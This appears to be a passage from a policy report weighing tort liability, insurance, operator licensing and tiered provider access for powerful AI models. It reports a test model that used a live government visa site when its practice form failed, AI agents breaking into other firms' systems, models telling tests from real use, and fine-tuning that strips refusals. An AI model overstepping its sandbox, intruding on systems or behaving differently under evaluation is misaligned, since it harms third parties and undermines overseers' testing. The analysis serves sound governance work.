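The two findings are compatible. A beginner may fail because of clumsy technique and contaminated samples, while a trained team with a good laboratory may lack only the advice a strong model can give. The trial has the better method because it compared people with and without AI, but the models it tested were about a year old when Anthropic published its assessment. Anthropic studied a current model, but a developer's judgement of its own product is weaker evidence than an independent experiment.

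Neither source covers the people in between, such as a biology graduate working alone. Neither estimates how many people would attempt an attack, which matters as much as how many could succeed. A regulator would need both numbers to apply HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000. Anthropic's finding is still a good reason to require strong safeguards on a model like Mythos 5, since the company found the danger in the version without them.

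## Why rules in advance and not only payment afterwards

A developer that expects to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to install strong safeguards even if no rule requires them. If that reason is strong enough, premise 4 fails, because the threat of a lawsuit forbids nothing and lets each company choose its own precautions, which makes it milder than a rule about who may run, modify or expose a system.

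Such lawsuits fall under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. In most cases the victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care (negligence) and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Economists value both rules mainly for their effect on behaviour before an accident. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

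### Shavell's four considerations

The American legal economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identified four considerations that decide between liability and regulation:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it
- whether that party might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to administer

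The reasons for setting rules in advance, and not only requiring payment afterwards, differ for a large developer, a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model and sells the result, and an anonymous individual who runs a downloaded model at home.

A large developer knows the most about its own model. It chose the training data, employs the people who test the model and sees how customers use it, and officials learn much of this from the company. Governments still know more about some dangers, such as the weak points of a power grid. A small firm understands its product but may lack the equipment to test how its fine-tuning changed the model's refusals, so an outside tester could easily know more. Someone planning an attack knows more about the risk than any official, but that does not justify leaving the precautions to that person.

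A large developer can pay for a hospital's lost records and perhaps for a billion-dollar outage, but not for an epidemic. A small firm may have little more than a few months' wages in the bank, and the law doesn't normally make its owners pay its debts. After a serious accident it goes bankrupt, and the victims share whatever is left. An individual usually has even less.

Victims can find a large developer easily, but they may never learn that its model was involved. OpenAI and other firms disclosed several break-ins by their agents only weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A victim of the small firm's product has to work out whether the fault lay in the original model, the fine-tuning or the way a customer used it. California's AB 316, described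 in Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that it acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The anonymous individual escapes unless investigators trace the attack to him, which is often difficult on open networks.

Regulation costs money every year even if nothing goes wrong, whereas courts act only when somebody sues. Supervising the five to eight companies subject to California's main duties is cheap compared with the damage they could do. Inspecting every small firm that fine-tunes a model would cost far more, and inspecting home computers would also be a serious intrusion. The cost objection to advance rules is therefore strongest for small firms and individuals, whom lawsuits deter least.

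Shavell usually recommends using both regulation and liability when such conflicts arise. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he explains that regulators set imperfect standards because they don't know enough about the risk, while liability deters too little because some parties can't pay and others are never sued. If a law combines the two, the standard secures a minimum of care, and a company that knows its model is unusually dangerous has a reason to do more because it may have to pay damages. In a 1983 working paper, he writes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment "ought to be directly constrained in important ways". He was not writing about AI, so the evidence on marginal risk still has to show that a given model poses such hazards.

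### When the damage exceeds what the firm owns

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion releases a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion in harm. The firm could halve that chance by spending $30 million on precautions, such as testing the model for longer and limiting which computers it can reach. The firm is strictly liable, and victims always sue.

| | For society | For the firm |
|---|---|---|
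| Loss if the accident happens | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $200 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $100 million | $5 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $100 million | $5 million |
| Saving minus the $30 million cost | $70 million gain | $25 million loss |

The firm skips the precaution, although it is worth more than three times its cost, because the other $19 billion of damage would fall on people the firm could never repay. This can happen even if nobody at the firm is malicious or mistaken about the risk.

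Negligence law helps only a little. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing after an accident. The firm then saves the whole $10 million, which is still less than $30 million.

Under strict liability, the precaution would pay for itself only if the firm were worth more than $6 billion. The largest AI developers are worth much more than that, but their market value depends on future profits, which investors will expect to shrink after a disaster, just as the claims arrive. Even a firm that could cover the full $20 billion would skip the precaution if it thought the victims had less than a 30 per cent chance of making it pay.

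A rule that requires the precaution solves the problem if officials know which precaution to require. Compulsory insurance could work even if they don't. An insurer that covers the whole $20 billion has to charge at least $200 million if the firm does nothing and could charge as little as $100 million if it takes the precaution. The firm then spends $30 million on the precaution to save $100 million in premiums.

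### Harm that payment cannot repair

Damages are meant to compensate victims and to deter people from injuring others. They can't compensate anyone for their own death, but a company that would owe millions for each death still has a reason to prevent deaths. However, American courts generally base these awards largely on what the survivors have lost, such as the dead person's income. A company may therefore owe little for killing someone with no dependants, which gives it much less reason to take care than the loss of a life warrants.

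Payment afterwards also does less to prevent further harm when a model's weights have been published, because the publisher cannot recall them. If attackers use the weights to shut down a hospital, a court can order the publisher to pay for that attack, but the next attackers already have their copies. The manufacturer of an ordinary product can usually recall it or change the design after the first few injuries, so early victims' lawsuits protect later customers.

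The most extreme AI disasters would leave no court or claimant. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He is one of the main defenders of liability for AI companies, so he treats this limit of compensation as a fault to correct within tort law.

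### The case for relying on liability

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) answers a proposal by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who gave tort law the smaller role of a "gap-filler" until proper regulation exists. Weil argues that the central problem is that developers create risks for other people, and that liability addresses it directly, because developers who have to pay for the harm must take those people's interests into account.

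Liability also makes better use of what developers know, because a court awarding damages under strict liability has to establish only what harm occurred and who caused it, while a regulator writing a safety standard has to specify what companies should do. If officials require a filter that blocks requests about known software flaws, and a developer later discovers that its agents can break into computers by guessing staff passwords, the filter rule doesn't help until officials amend it. Under liability, the developer already has a financial reason to fix the problem. Liability also doesn't depend on a computing threshold, so it applies to distilled models and small fine-tuned ones that the frontier statutes leave out.

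DT Next's *Product liability*, a republished newspaper editorial, points out that product liability laws already exist and that lawsuits forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to change how they did business. These changes came slowly, after many people had been injured or killed. Regulators also set safety standards for cars and aircraft. The editorial calls liability an incomplete answer for AI.

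The developers' superior knowledge can also be an argument against relying on liability. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. A company that tests for a danger and finds it creates evidence for a future negligence claim, while a company that never tests can say it didn't know. Courts may still hold that it should have known, but that is harder to prove. Strict liability makes ignorance a weaker defence. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to investigate frontier developers before anything goes wrong.

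Near misses show why such a power matters. Between May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website. The practice version of the form had failed to load, so the model found the real one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the State Department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself reported the episode. Hardly anybody suffered a loss that gave them a reason to sue. But the incident is useful evidence about how agents behave when a restriction fails, and a duty to report such incidents would make that evidence available even if a developer preferred to keep quiet.

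### Weil's proposals for stronger liability

Weil's summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* faults existing American law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for limiting punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation. His proposal, outlined in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

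American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Strict liability would spare victims from having to show which engineer made which mistake, a great advantage when even the developer can't fully explain a model's behaviour. But the activity must be uncommon, so the comparison fits training frontier models, which very few companies do, better than ordinary use by millions of people.

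The punitive damages are meant to charge companies for a catastrophe before it happens. Suppose the $1 billion firm also has a 50 per cent chance of a smaller accident that does $100 million in damage, that the same precaution would halve both risks, and that at most one of the accidents can occur. The firm would never pay $19 billion of the catastrophe's cost, an expected shortfall of $190 million. If a court adds $380 million in punitive damages to the smaller claim, the expected extra payment is also $190 million. The precaution then saves the firm an expected $125 million, the same amount it saves society, so the firm takes the precaution.

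This works only if small accidents are fairly common. If the smaller accident had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the court would have to add $3.8 billion, which the firm doesn't have. The addition would be 38 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards far above nine times the compensation are rarely constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, which is as hard for jurors as for regulators.

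Weil would allow these damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. In an online comment, he concedes that companies might otherwise remove the "warning shots" without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, a developer could train a model not to send embarrassing emails while leaving it just as able to attack a power grid.

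Insurers have no long record of AI disasters from which to set prices, and they may refuse to cover the worst ones. If the law forbids a company to operate without a policy and nobody will sell it one, insurers have in effect banned the activity. That may be the right result for a dangerous model, but a legislature should anticipate it. A duty to insure is also a rule imposed in advance, so even this liability-based programme doesn't rely only on payment afterwards.

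### Ball's safe harbour

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposes protection from lawsuits as a reward for meeting safety standards. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers that choose to apply. Certified developers would get a safe harbour, which is protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

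*Putting Private Governance into Action*, published on Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes a version for individual states that goes further and would protect certified developers from all tort liability in the state. The private body would publish technical standards and audit each developer once a year. A developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose its protection.

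Ball expects AI to become a foundation for the whole economy, like electricity or telecommunications. In *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, he argues that American law has removed or severely limited liability for what customers do with such services, while leaving the providers liable for their own failures. He thinks that if almost every industry used Anthropic's models, no firm could carry the risk of everything its customers did with them. He would still hold a developer liable if a model escaped during internal testing and began to scam people.

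The comparison with electricity is less convincing for a hosted model. A power company can't tell whether a customer is lighting a kitchen or a forger's workshop, but an AI provider can examine requests, refuse them and close the account. The provider is often the only party that could have stopped the misuse. It may also be the only one that can pay damages, because the criminal is likely to be poor or impossible to find. If so, a safe harbour for providers would leave victims unable to recover damages.

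One reader replied on Hyperdimensional that Ball's plan isn't the compromise he says it is. Companies can already cite compliance with industry standards as evidence that they took due care, and Ball would turn that evidence into an effective shield against liability. A certified developer that discovered a new danger would also have less reason to do more than the certificate required, which gives up the main advantage of combining regulation with liability in Shavell's model. Anton Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's market-driven approach but thinks it has limits for AI that transforms society and for development under national-security control, where market incentives may be much weaker.

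Competing certifiers might also lower their standards to attract developers. Ball would let the government withdraw a negligent certifier's authorisation, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Officials might hesitate to use a penalty that also harms careful developers. Ball has also suggested removing the protection above a threshold such as $500 million in damage. This would help the victims of a large accident, but the $1 billion firm still couldn't pay for $20 billion in damage.

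### The American inquiry into existing law

The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force has to consider whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). Its head, Jay Clayton, has already said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)).

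Courts may not readily order compensation for harm caused by AI. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that they haven't fully tested how existing law applies to AI, particularly where a claim depends on intent or knowledge. Hugging Face, an AI company whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, would be well placed to recover its losses, because it knows who was responsible and OpenAI can afford to pay. If even Hugging Face couldn't, a hospital that didn't know who had attacked it would have little hope of compensation.

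On 4 November, the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, promised an account of all the laws that apply to AI companies "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws that apply*. The press had reported no such list by early December. The task force also urged agencies to relax liability for cybersecurity incidents so that companies would report them. Press accounts disagree about who would benefit. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI attackers overwhelm, while Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet that relayed a Bloomberg report, describes a 12-month limit intended to get AI companies to report. Relief for developers would bring in more information but weaken deterrence, whereas relief for the victims of attacks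 would leave developers' incentives unchanged.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley wants Congress to make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. He calls the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", but recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence, so a company that carelessly caused harm could pay nothing under his rule. Weil's strict liability is much closer to that principle because it doesn't require proof of fault.

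Four advocacy groups are trying to use tort law before any catastrophe happens. In November 2026, they asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing and releasing new models, arguing that the work is a public nuisance, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. If they won, a judge would impose a ban in advance, with no staff to test models and after hearing from only a few of the people affected. A legislature or regulator is better placed to make that decision.

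The task force can settle only part of the question. If it finds that existing law covers break-ins by agents, the case for relying on liability would be stronger for rich developers whose victims can identify them, but no stronger for bankrupt firms or anonymous attackers.

### Who needs a rule in advance

For a large developer, liability may be enough to deal with repairable damage, such as lost records, provided that victims can find out what happened. A duty to report incidents is justified because it helps them find out. Liability is not enough for catastrophic harm, because no developer could pay for it, so liability alone gives developers little reason to take some of the precautions needed. An outside audit of a developer's tests and safeguards is one way to check that it has taken them.

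Insurance is better suited to the small firm. The law could require the firm to have insurance, or prove it has enough money to pay for damage, before it sells a fine-tuned model or connects it to outside computers. The researcher in case B could face the same requirement, with the amount depending on what his agent can reach. While the machine stays offline, as in cases A and C, the chance of damage to others is usually too small to justify the expense.

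Payment afterwards works worst for publishing model weights (case D), because the publisher can't recall them and may be unable to pay for harm that others cause with them. If a model's marginal risk is high, this supports an independent test before release.

An anonymous criminal who can avoid a lawsuit can usually ignore an insurance rule too. A rule is more likely to work if it applies to someone officials can find, such as the company that rents computing power to the criminal or the developer that decides whether to publish the model's weights. Justifying a licence for everyone who runs a powerful model would require a further argument that officials can identify unsafe operators better than insurers and auditors can.

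## Who may run a powerful system

Officials already try to identify unsafe operators in some fields by testing drivers before letting them on the road and by licensing doctors and pharmacists. *Licensing Parents*, by the American philosopher Hugh LaFollette (1980), gives a general argument for such requirements and uses it to conclude that parents should need a licence too. Few people accept that conclusion, but the argument is worth applying to AI regardless.

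### When an activity needs a licence

LaFollette holds that the state has good reason to regulate an activity that can harm other people and takes a certain competence to do safely. If there is also a moderately reliable way to test that competence, the state should require a licence. Driving meets all three conditions because bad drivers kill people, safe driving takes skill, and an examiner can usually recognise someone who lacks it.

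Thirty years later, LaFollette (2010), in *Licensing parents revisited*, focused on professionals and the people who depend on them. Pušić (2016), in *A Non-Ethical Argument Against Parental Licensing*, quotes LaFollette's new conditions for licensing. The harm must now fall on the people the licence holder serves, such as a surgeon's patients, and the benefits of licensing must outweigh any theoretical reasons against it. Cohen, in *The Harm Principle and Parental Licensing*, interprets the requirement for a reliable test as part of that weighing.

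The 1980 wording about harm suits AI better, because a stranger's AI agent can attack a hospital that is not the stranger's client. The later comparison of benefits and costs is an improvement, because even a reliable test can have costs that exceed its benefits.

Every licensing requirement stops some people who have done nothing wrong. LaFollette shares the usual suspicion of such prior restraint, but accepts it if the activity could easily cause serious harm and the restriction isn't very onerous, as with a driving test, which people can retake if they fail.

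He also admits that tests are sometimes wrong, since some good drivers freeze in the exam and some bad ones get lucky. He replies that a test only has to exclude the very bad, and that we don't abolish medical licences just because examiners sometimes err. If a test is faulty enough, however, the state should stop licensing until it has a better one. In a footnote, he adds that a test can be less reliable if the possible harm is extreme and the restriction minor, but must be extremely accurate if the harm is small and the restriction severe.

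Officials might refuse licences to people they dislike. LaFollette answers that they could do the same with driving licences, and that applicants can appeal or try again with a different examiner. Shields (2020), in *Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction*, takes the danger more seriously. He cites babies taken illegally from unmarried mothers in Ireland and Britain, and indigenous children taken from their families in Australia and Canada, and says we should expect a parental licensing scheme to have similar effects. An AI licence wouldn't break up families, but we should still judge a licensing scheme by how its staff are likely to run it.

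### Objections that apply beyond parents

Cohen would license an activity only if it is statistically likely to cause wrongful harm. Boxing can injure people and takes skill, but he wouldn't license it, because a boxer who follows the rules wrongs nobody. The likelihood of harm can be low, since he accepts driving licences even though road accidents injure fewer than 1 per cent of Americans in a year. He would drop licences for doctors because he doesn't think they are likely to wrong their patients.

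Cohen mentions certification as an alternative for professions like medicine. A certificate shows customers who has passed a test but leaves everyone free to practise. It protects people only if they can choose whom to deal with, and Cohen points out that newborn babies can't choose their parents. A hospital likewise can't choose who runs AI agents in another city, so voluntary certificates for operators would do little to protect third parties.

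Pušić reports Frisch's (1982) objection that existing licences test whether people can do something now, whereas a parental licence would have to predict how they will behave later. An AI licence faces the same difficulty if it is meant to exclude people who would misuse a model.

### Do the conditions fit AI?

An offline model (case A) meets the harm condition only if something dangerous leaves the room. An agent with an internet connection (case B) meets it more easily, since it can reach other people's computers. But Cohen's standard requires a rate of harm, and AI agents have no figures comparable to those for road accidents. News reports cover break-ins but not how many agents ran that week without damaging anything.

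Running an agent safely takes competence. The operator has to decide which passwords the agent gets and which computers it can reach, recognise when text on a web page has started to steer it, and know how to stop it. These skills prevent accidents, but they don't prevent misuse and may make it worse. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices got little measurable help from AI models, while Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced attackers. A licence that tested only skill would therefore admit the people best able to carry out an attack.

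### Testing the operator's skill

A driving test works because the examiner watches the applicant do what the licence permits. An equivalent test for people who run AI agents could take place on a closed network. The applicant would give an agent a task, and the examiner would plant a malicious instruction on a page the agent reads. The applicant would then have to notice the change in the agent's behaviour and stop the agent.

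Such an exam is feasible, but nobody knows whether people who pass it would cause fewer accidents. LaFollette suggested following parents after a test and comparing their scores with later cases of abuse. The same method could work here, although the systems might change before the results came in. Anthropic introduced four versions of Mythos, its model class for cybersecurity and biology, between April and November 2026. Expertise also does not guarantee safe operation, since leading AI companies ran the agents behind several of that year's break-ins.

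### Testing the operator's intentions

A provider that checks someone's identity can learn whether the person has a criminal record or a history of honest security work, but not what the person plans to do next. Like Mill's poison register, an identity check deters people mainly by making them easier to catch.

Criminals can also forge the evidence that identity checks rely on. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026) cites a survey in which 58 per cent of companies with over $1 billion in yearly revenue had faced AI-generated documents or deepfake attacks in the previous year. The survey's co-author, Trulioo, sells identity checks, and the figure includes failed attempts. The survey gives a reason to doubt scanned passports, but it doesn't show how often identity checks fail.

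Even a good test of intentions would wrongly refuse many people, because few applicants mean harm. Shields discusses this problem in relation to child abuse, drawing on work by Michael Wald and Michael Sandmire. Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a powerful model, ten of them plan an attack, and a test catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest applicants. The test would refuse about 5,000 honest people, and only about one refusal in 560 would stop an attacker.

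Shields doesn't think mistakes of this kind rule out licensing, since a child's interest in avoiding abuse matters much more than an adult's interest in being a parent. Someone could argue similarly that preventing nine attacks on hospitals justifies 5,000 refusals. On LaFollette's sliding scale, how accurate the test must be depends on how much refused applicants lose. If they can still use the model with its normal safeguards, they lose fairly little and a weak test may be good enough. If they can't use any powerful model, the same test is much too inaccurate.

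### Testing the system

In a model evaluation, testers examine the AI system instead of its user by giving it a set of tasks and recording what it can do and what its safeguards block. In October 2026, Anthropic published such an evaluation of its Claude Opus 5.5 model, using a benchmark of ten multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted each operation five times under each level of safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

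With the ordinary safeguards, the system blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the safeguards for verified defenders, it blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With the safeguards for approved attack testers, it blocked none and the model succeeded 34 times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this is effectively the same as the 67.6 per cent success rate without any safeguards.

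These results show that the safeguards make a large difference on the same model. But the company tested its own product, and ten operations can't cover all the ways a patient attacker might disguise a request.

Tests may not show how a system will behave when nobody is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, although not as well as people could. A model that can tell the difference might behave better during tests. The study doesn't show that any model does this, but it makes a good test score weaker evidence of safety.

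A test result also holds only for the set-up that the testers used. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the same model often does better if it gets more computing time to work on a problem. New tools can make it more dangerous too, so passing an evaluation in a chat window doesn't show that a model is safe to run as an agent with a list of a company's passwords.

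### Rules for companies, models and uses

Most AI laws don't test operators. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan compare three other criteria for deciding whom a rule covers.

| What the rule depends on | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Computation used in training, as in California's vetoed SB 1047 | Small models that become powerful with more computing time |
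| The use | Decisions about jobs, loans or healthcare, as in Texas's HB 1709 | Dangers that arise in training, before anyone uses the model |
| The company | Yearly spending of over $1 billion on AI research | Small developers, and people who run other companies' models |

Their example for models is OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. It owed much of its ability to the time it spent working through each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's computing threshold. The threshold is also hard to define. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, for example, a regulator must decide whether to count the wasted computation.

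Rules on how AI is used can cover too much. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required written risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could have applied to a business that advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. A user can also do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

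Those who prefer rules for companies over rules for models compare AI developers to banks. A medicine usually doesn't become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it, but a bank's bad decisions can quickly make a safe product risky. AI developers likewise keep changing their models and safeguards after release. Rules for the company can also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor vetting of staff or the theft of a secret training method. A developer might split itself into smaller firms to stay under the limit, but courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic in other industries.

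Their proposal suits the largest developers but doesn't settle who may run a model. The researcher spends far less than $1 billion, so the rule doesn't apply in any of the four cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that dangerous abilities may spread well beyond the leading companies, and say they have no very good answer if that happens. They write that strict rules on possessing and using powerful models might then be necessary, but would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

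Rules on how people use a powerful system can restrict dangerous acts without making honest researchers pass a test or wait for a permit. The law already forbids breaking into someone else's computer, whoever does it and whatever tool they use. Another rule could require anyone who connects an agent to the internet to limit what it can reach.

### The licensing proposal of 2023

Government licences had prominent supporters early in the debate. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies, called for safety standards, a way to enforce them, and requirements for developers to register with regulators and report to them. One option for enforcement was to require a government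 licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one.

The proposal applied to developers and would not have required ordinary users to take a test. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included an independent licensing body in a legislative framework that September, but Congress didn't enact it. American states later adopted weaker versions of the other two ideas, while the president's 2026 executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing of new models. China's filing rule for public services, which works much like a permit, is closer to what Anderljung and colleagues described.

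### Access by degrees

While governments were rejecting licences, AI companies introduced their own permission systems. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) had described the basic idea, in which a developer offers a model only through its own service. This makes the model harder to modify or copy. The developer can also give different users different levels of access.

Anthropic used this approach for Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use the Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more, which had to meet its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 6 October, it merged the project with a programme for other security teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful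 AI models to more security teams*.

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak.

| Level of access | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, and individuals who have reported software flaws before | Malware analysis, investigation of incidents, checking of flaws |
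| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems whose owners agree |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A few organisations that Anthropic vets with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and similar targets |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the powerful GPT-6 Astra model |

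A user with Blue access can use Astra, but only with its standard safeguards. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Fable has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. Requiring this kind of permission restricts people much less than requiring a driving licence, because people without the permission can still use most of the model.

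LaFollette's milder proposal for licensing parents is similar. Parents with a licence would get a tax break, and those without one would keep their children and be no worse off than before. By his sliding scale, a scheme that only withholds an advantage can use a less accurate test.

The companies also keep checking users after admitting them. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. This partly answers Frisch's objection about predicting behaviour, since a provider that can see suspicious requests doesn't need to rely entirely on an applicant's promises.

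### Who checks the gatekeeper?

OpenAI judges applicants on their identity, the risk, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Two equally safe applicants could get different answers because the last criterion measures how useful they are. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. The company's guide tells users to contact support if the system blocks a legitimate request, but it doesn't mention outside review or a way to appeal a refusal.

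Anthropic involves the US government in vetting applicants for its highest level of access, which provides a second opinion that the public can't inspect. Outsiders can compare the published criteria, but they can't tell whether a company applies them consistently without seeing the applications it refused. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

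A legislature could deal with part of this problem without choosing the users itself. It could require large providers to decide on access requests within a fixed time, explain refusals and let an independent auditor examine a sample of their decisions. The auditor could check, for instance, whether two hospitals with the same safeguards got the same answer.

### A hospital's security team

A hospital security team that wants an AI agent to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network can apply for Anthropic's Defense level, which usually means a wait of a few days. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most companies start with Blue. Critical infrastructure organisations and nonprofits can also ask OpenAI for subsidised access, though its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that asking doesn't guarantee it.

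If the team wants the agent to simulate an attack, it needs a higher level of access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Anthropic may take a few weeks to review the application and requires business verification, phishing-resistant sign-in and controlled credentials. Even at that level, the safeguards block actions that could cause physical harm, which might rule out some tests of the pumps that deliver drugs to patients.

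LaFollette's conditions about harm and competence apply here. An agent that overloads the wrong server could stop a ward's staff from reading patients' records. But the companies mostly check that the hospital is genuine and protects its accounts. Their checks don't establish that the team can run an agent safely on a network that doctors are using.

The law could address that danger directly by requiring the team to test the agent on a copy of the network first, restrict what it can reach and have someone on duty who can stop it. A state licence would add little, because the hospital is easy to find and inspect and can insure itself. Waiting for a licence could also do harm by giving criminals time to attack weaknesses the hospital hadn't yet found.

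Some work may not require broad access. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company lets business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 inside a separate security product. If a product only looks for flaws and suggests repairs, the provider needs to know much less about its users.

### An independent researcher

A self-employed researcher suspects that a widely used program for medical records has a serious flaw. If she has reported flaws before, she may qualify for Anthropic's Defense level. OpenAI lets her apply for Blue if she is at least 18, has a suitable paid plan, proves her identity and protects her account with a physical security key.

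She may have to write code that exploits the flaw to show that it matters. Both companies reserve that work for levels that individuals can't apply for, although OpenAI says it has made some exceptions. Organisations can supervise their staff and are more likely to be able to pay for damage, which are sensible reasons to prefer them. But having an employer is a poor measure of skill or honesty, since she may be more careful than the hospital's team and a criminal can register a company.

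A fairer rule would let her address the same concerns in other ways, such as taking a practical exam and buying insurance. Cohen mentions learner's permits, which let people drive under supervision before they have a licence. A provider could similarly let her develop the code on a closed network, against a copy of the program, while the provider's staff watched. A beginner has a harder problem, because she needs a record of reported flaws to get the access that would help her find them. She can start building that record with the ordinary models, which Anthropic lets people use to find flaws in their own code.

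If a provider refuses her, she has no right to appeal or to see a different examiner, which is the protection LaFollette's reply about abuse depends on. She can try another company, but that won't help if it also accepts only organisations. Her remaining option is to download an open-weight model and run it at home, where no provider checks who she is or what she does with it.

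## Modifying a model and publishing its weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals (case C) and post the result for others (case D). The two cases are closely connected because publishing a model's weights lets anybody modify the model, and publishing them is more dangerous when the model is easy to modify.

### What a modification can change

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes refusal the most probable reply, but it leaves most of the model's knowledge in the weights. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, which makes compliance the probable reply again. This extra training can be short because it only has to change how the model responds, not teach it chemistry or programming.

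*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research on changes made by downstream developers, meaning anyone who modifies a model that someone else developed. One team covertly trained GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Another found that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a firm that adapts a model for customer service might damage its safeguards without noticing.

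Modification can also add abilities. A downstream developer can train a model on specialist data, give it tools, or write software that breaks a task into steps and calls the model for each one. Williams and colleagues cite a study which found that most of these techniques improved performance as much as using more than five times the training computation would have, and many as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The study measured scores on ordinary benchmarks rather than danger, but a model that gets better at programming may also get better at attacking programs.

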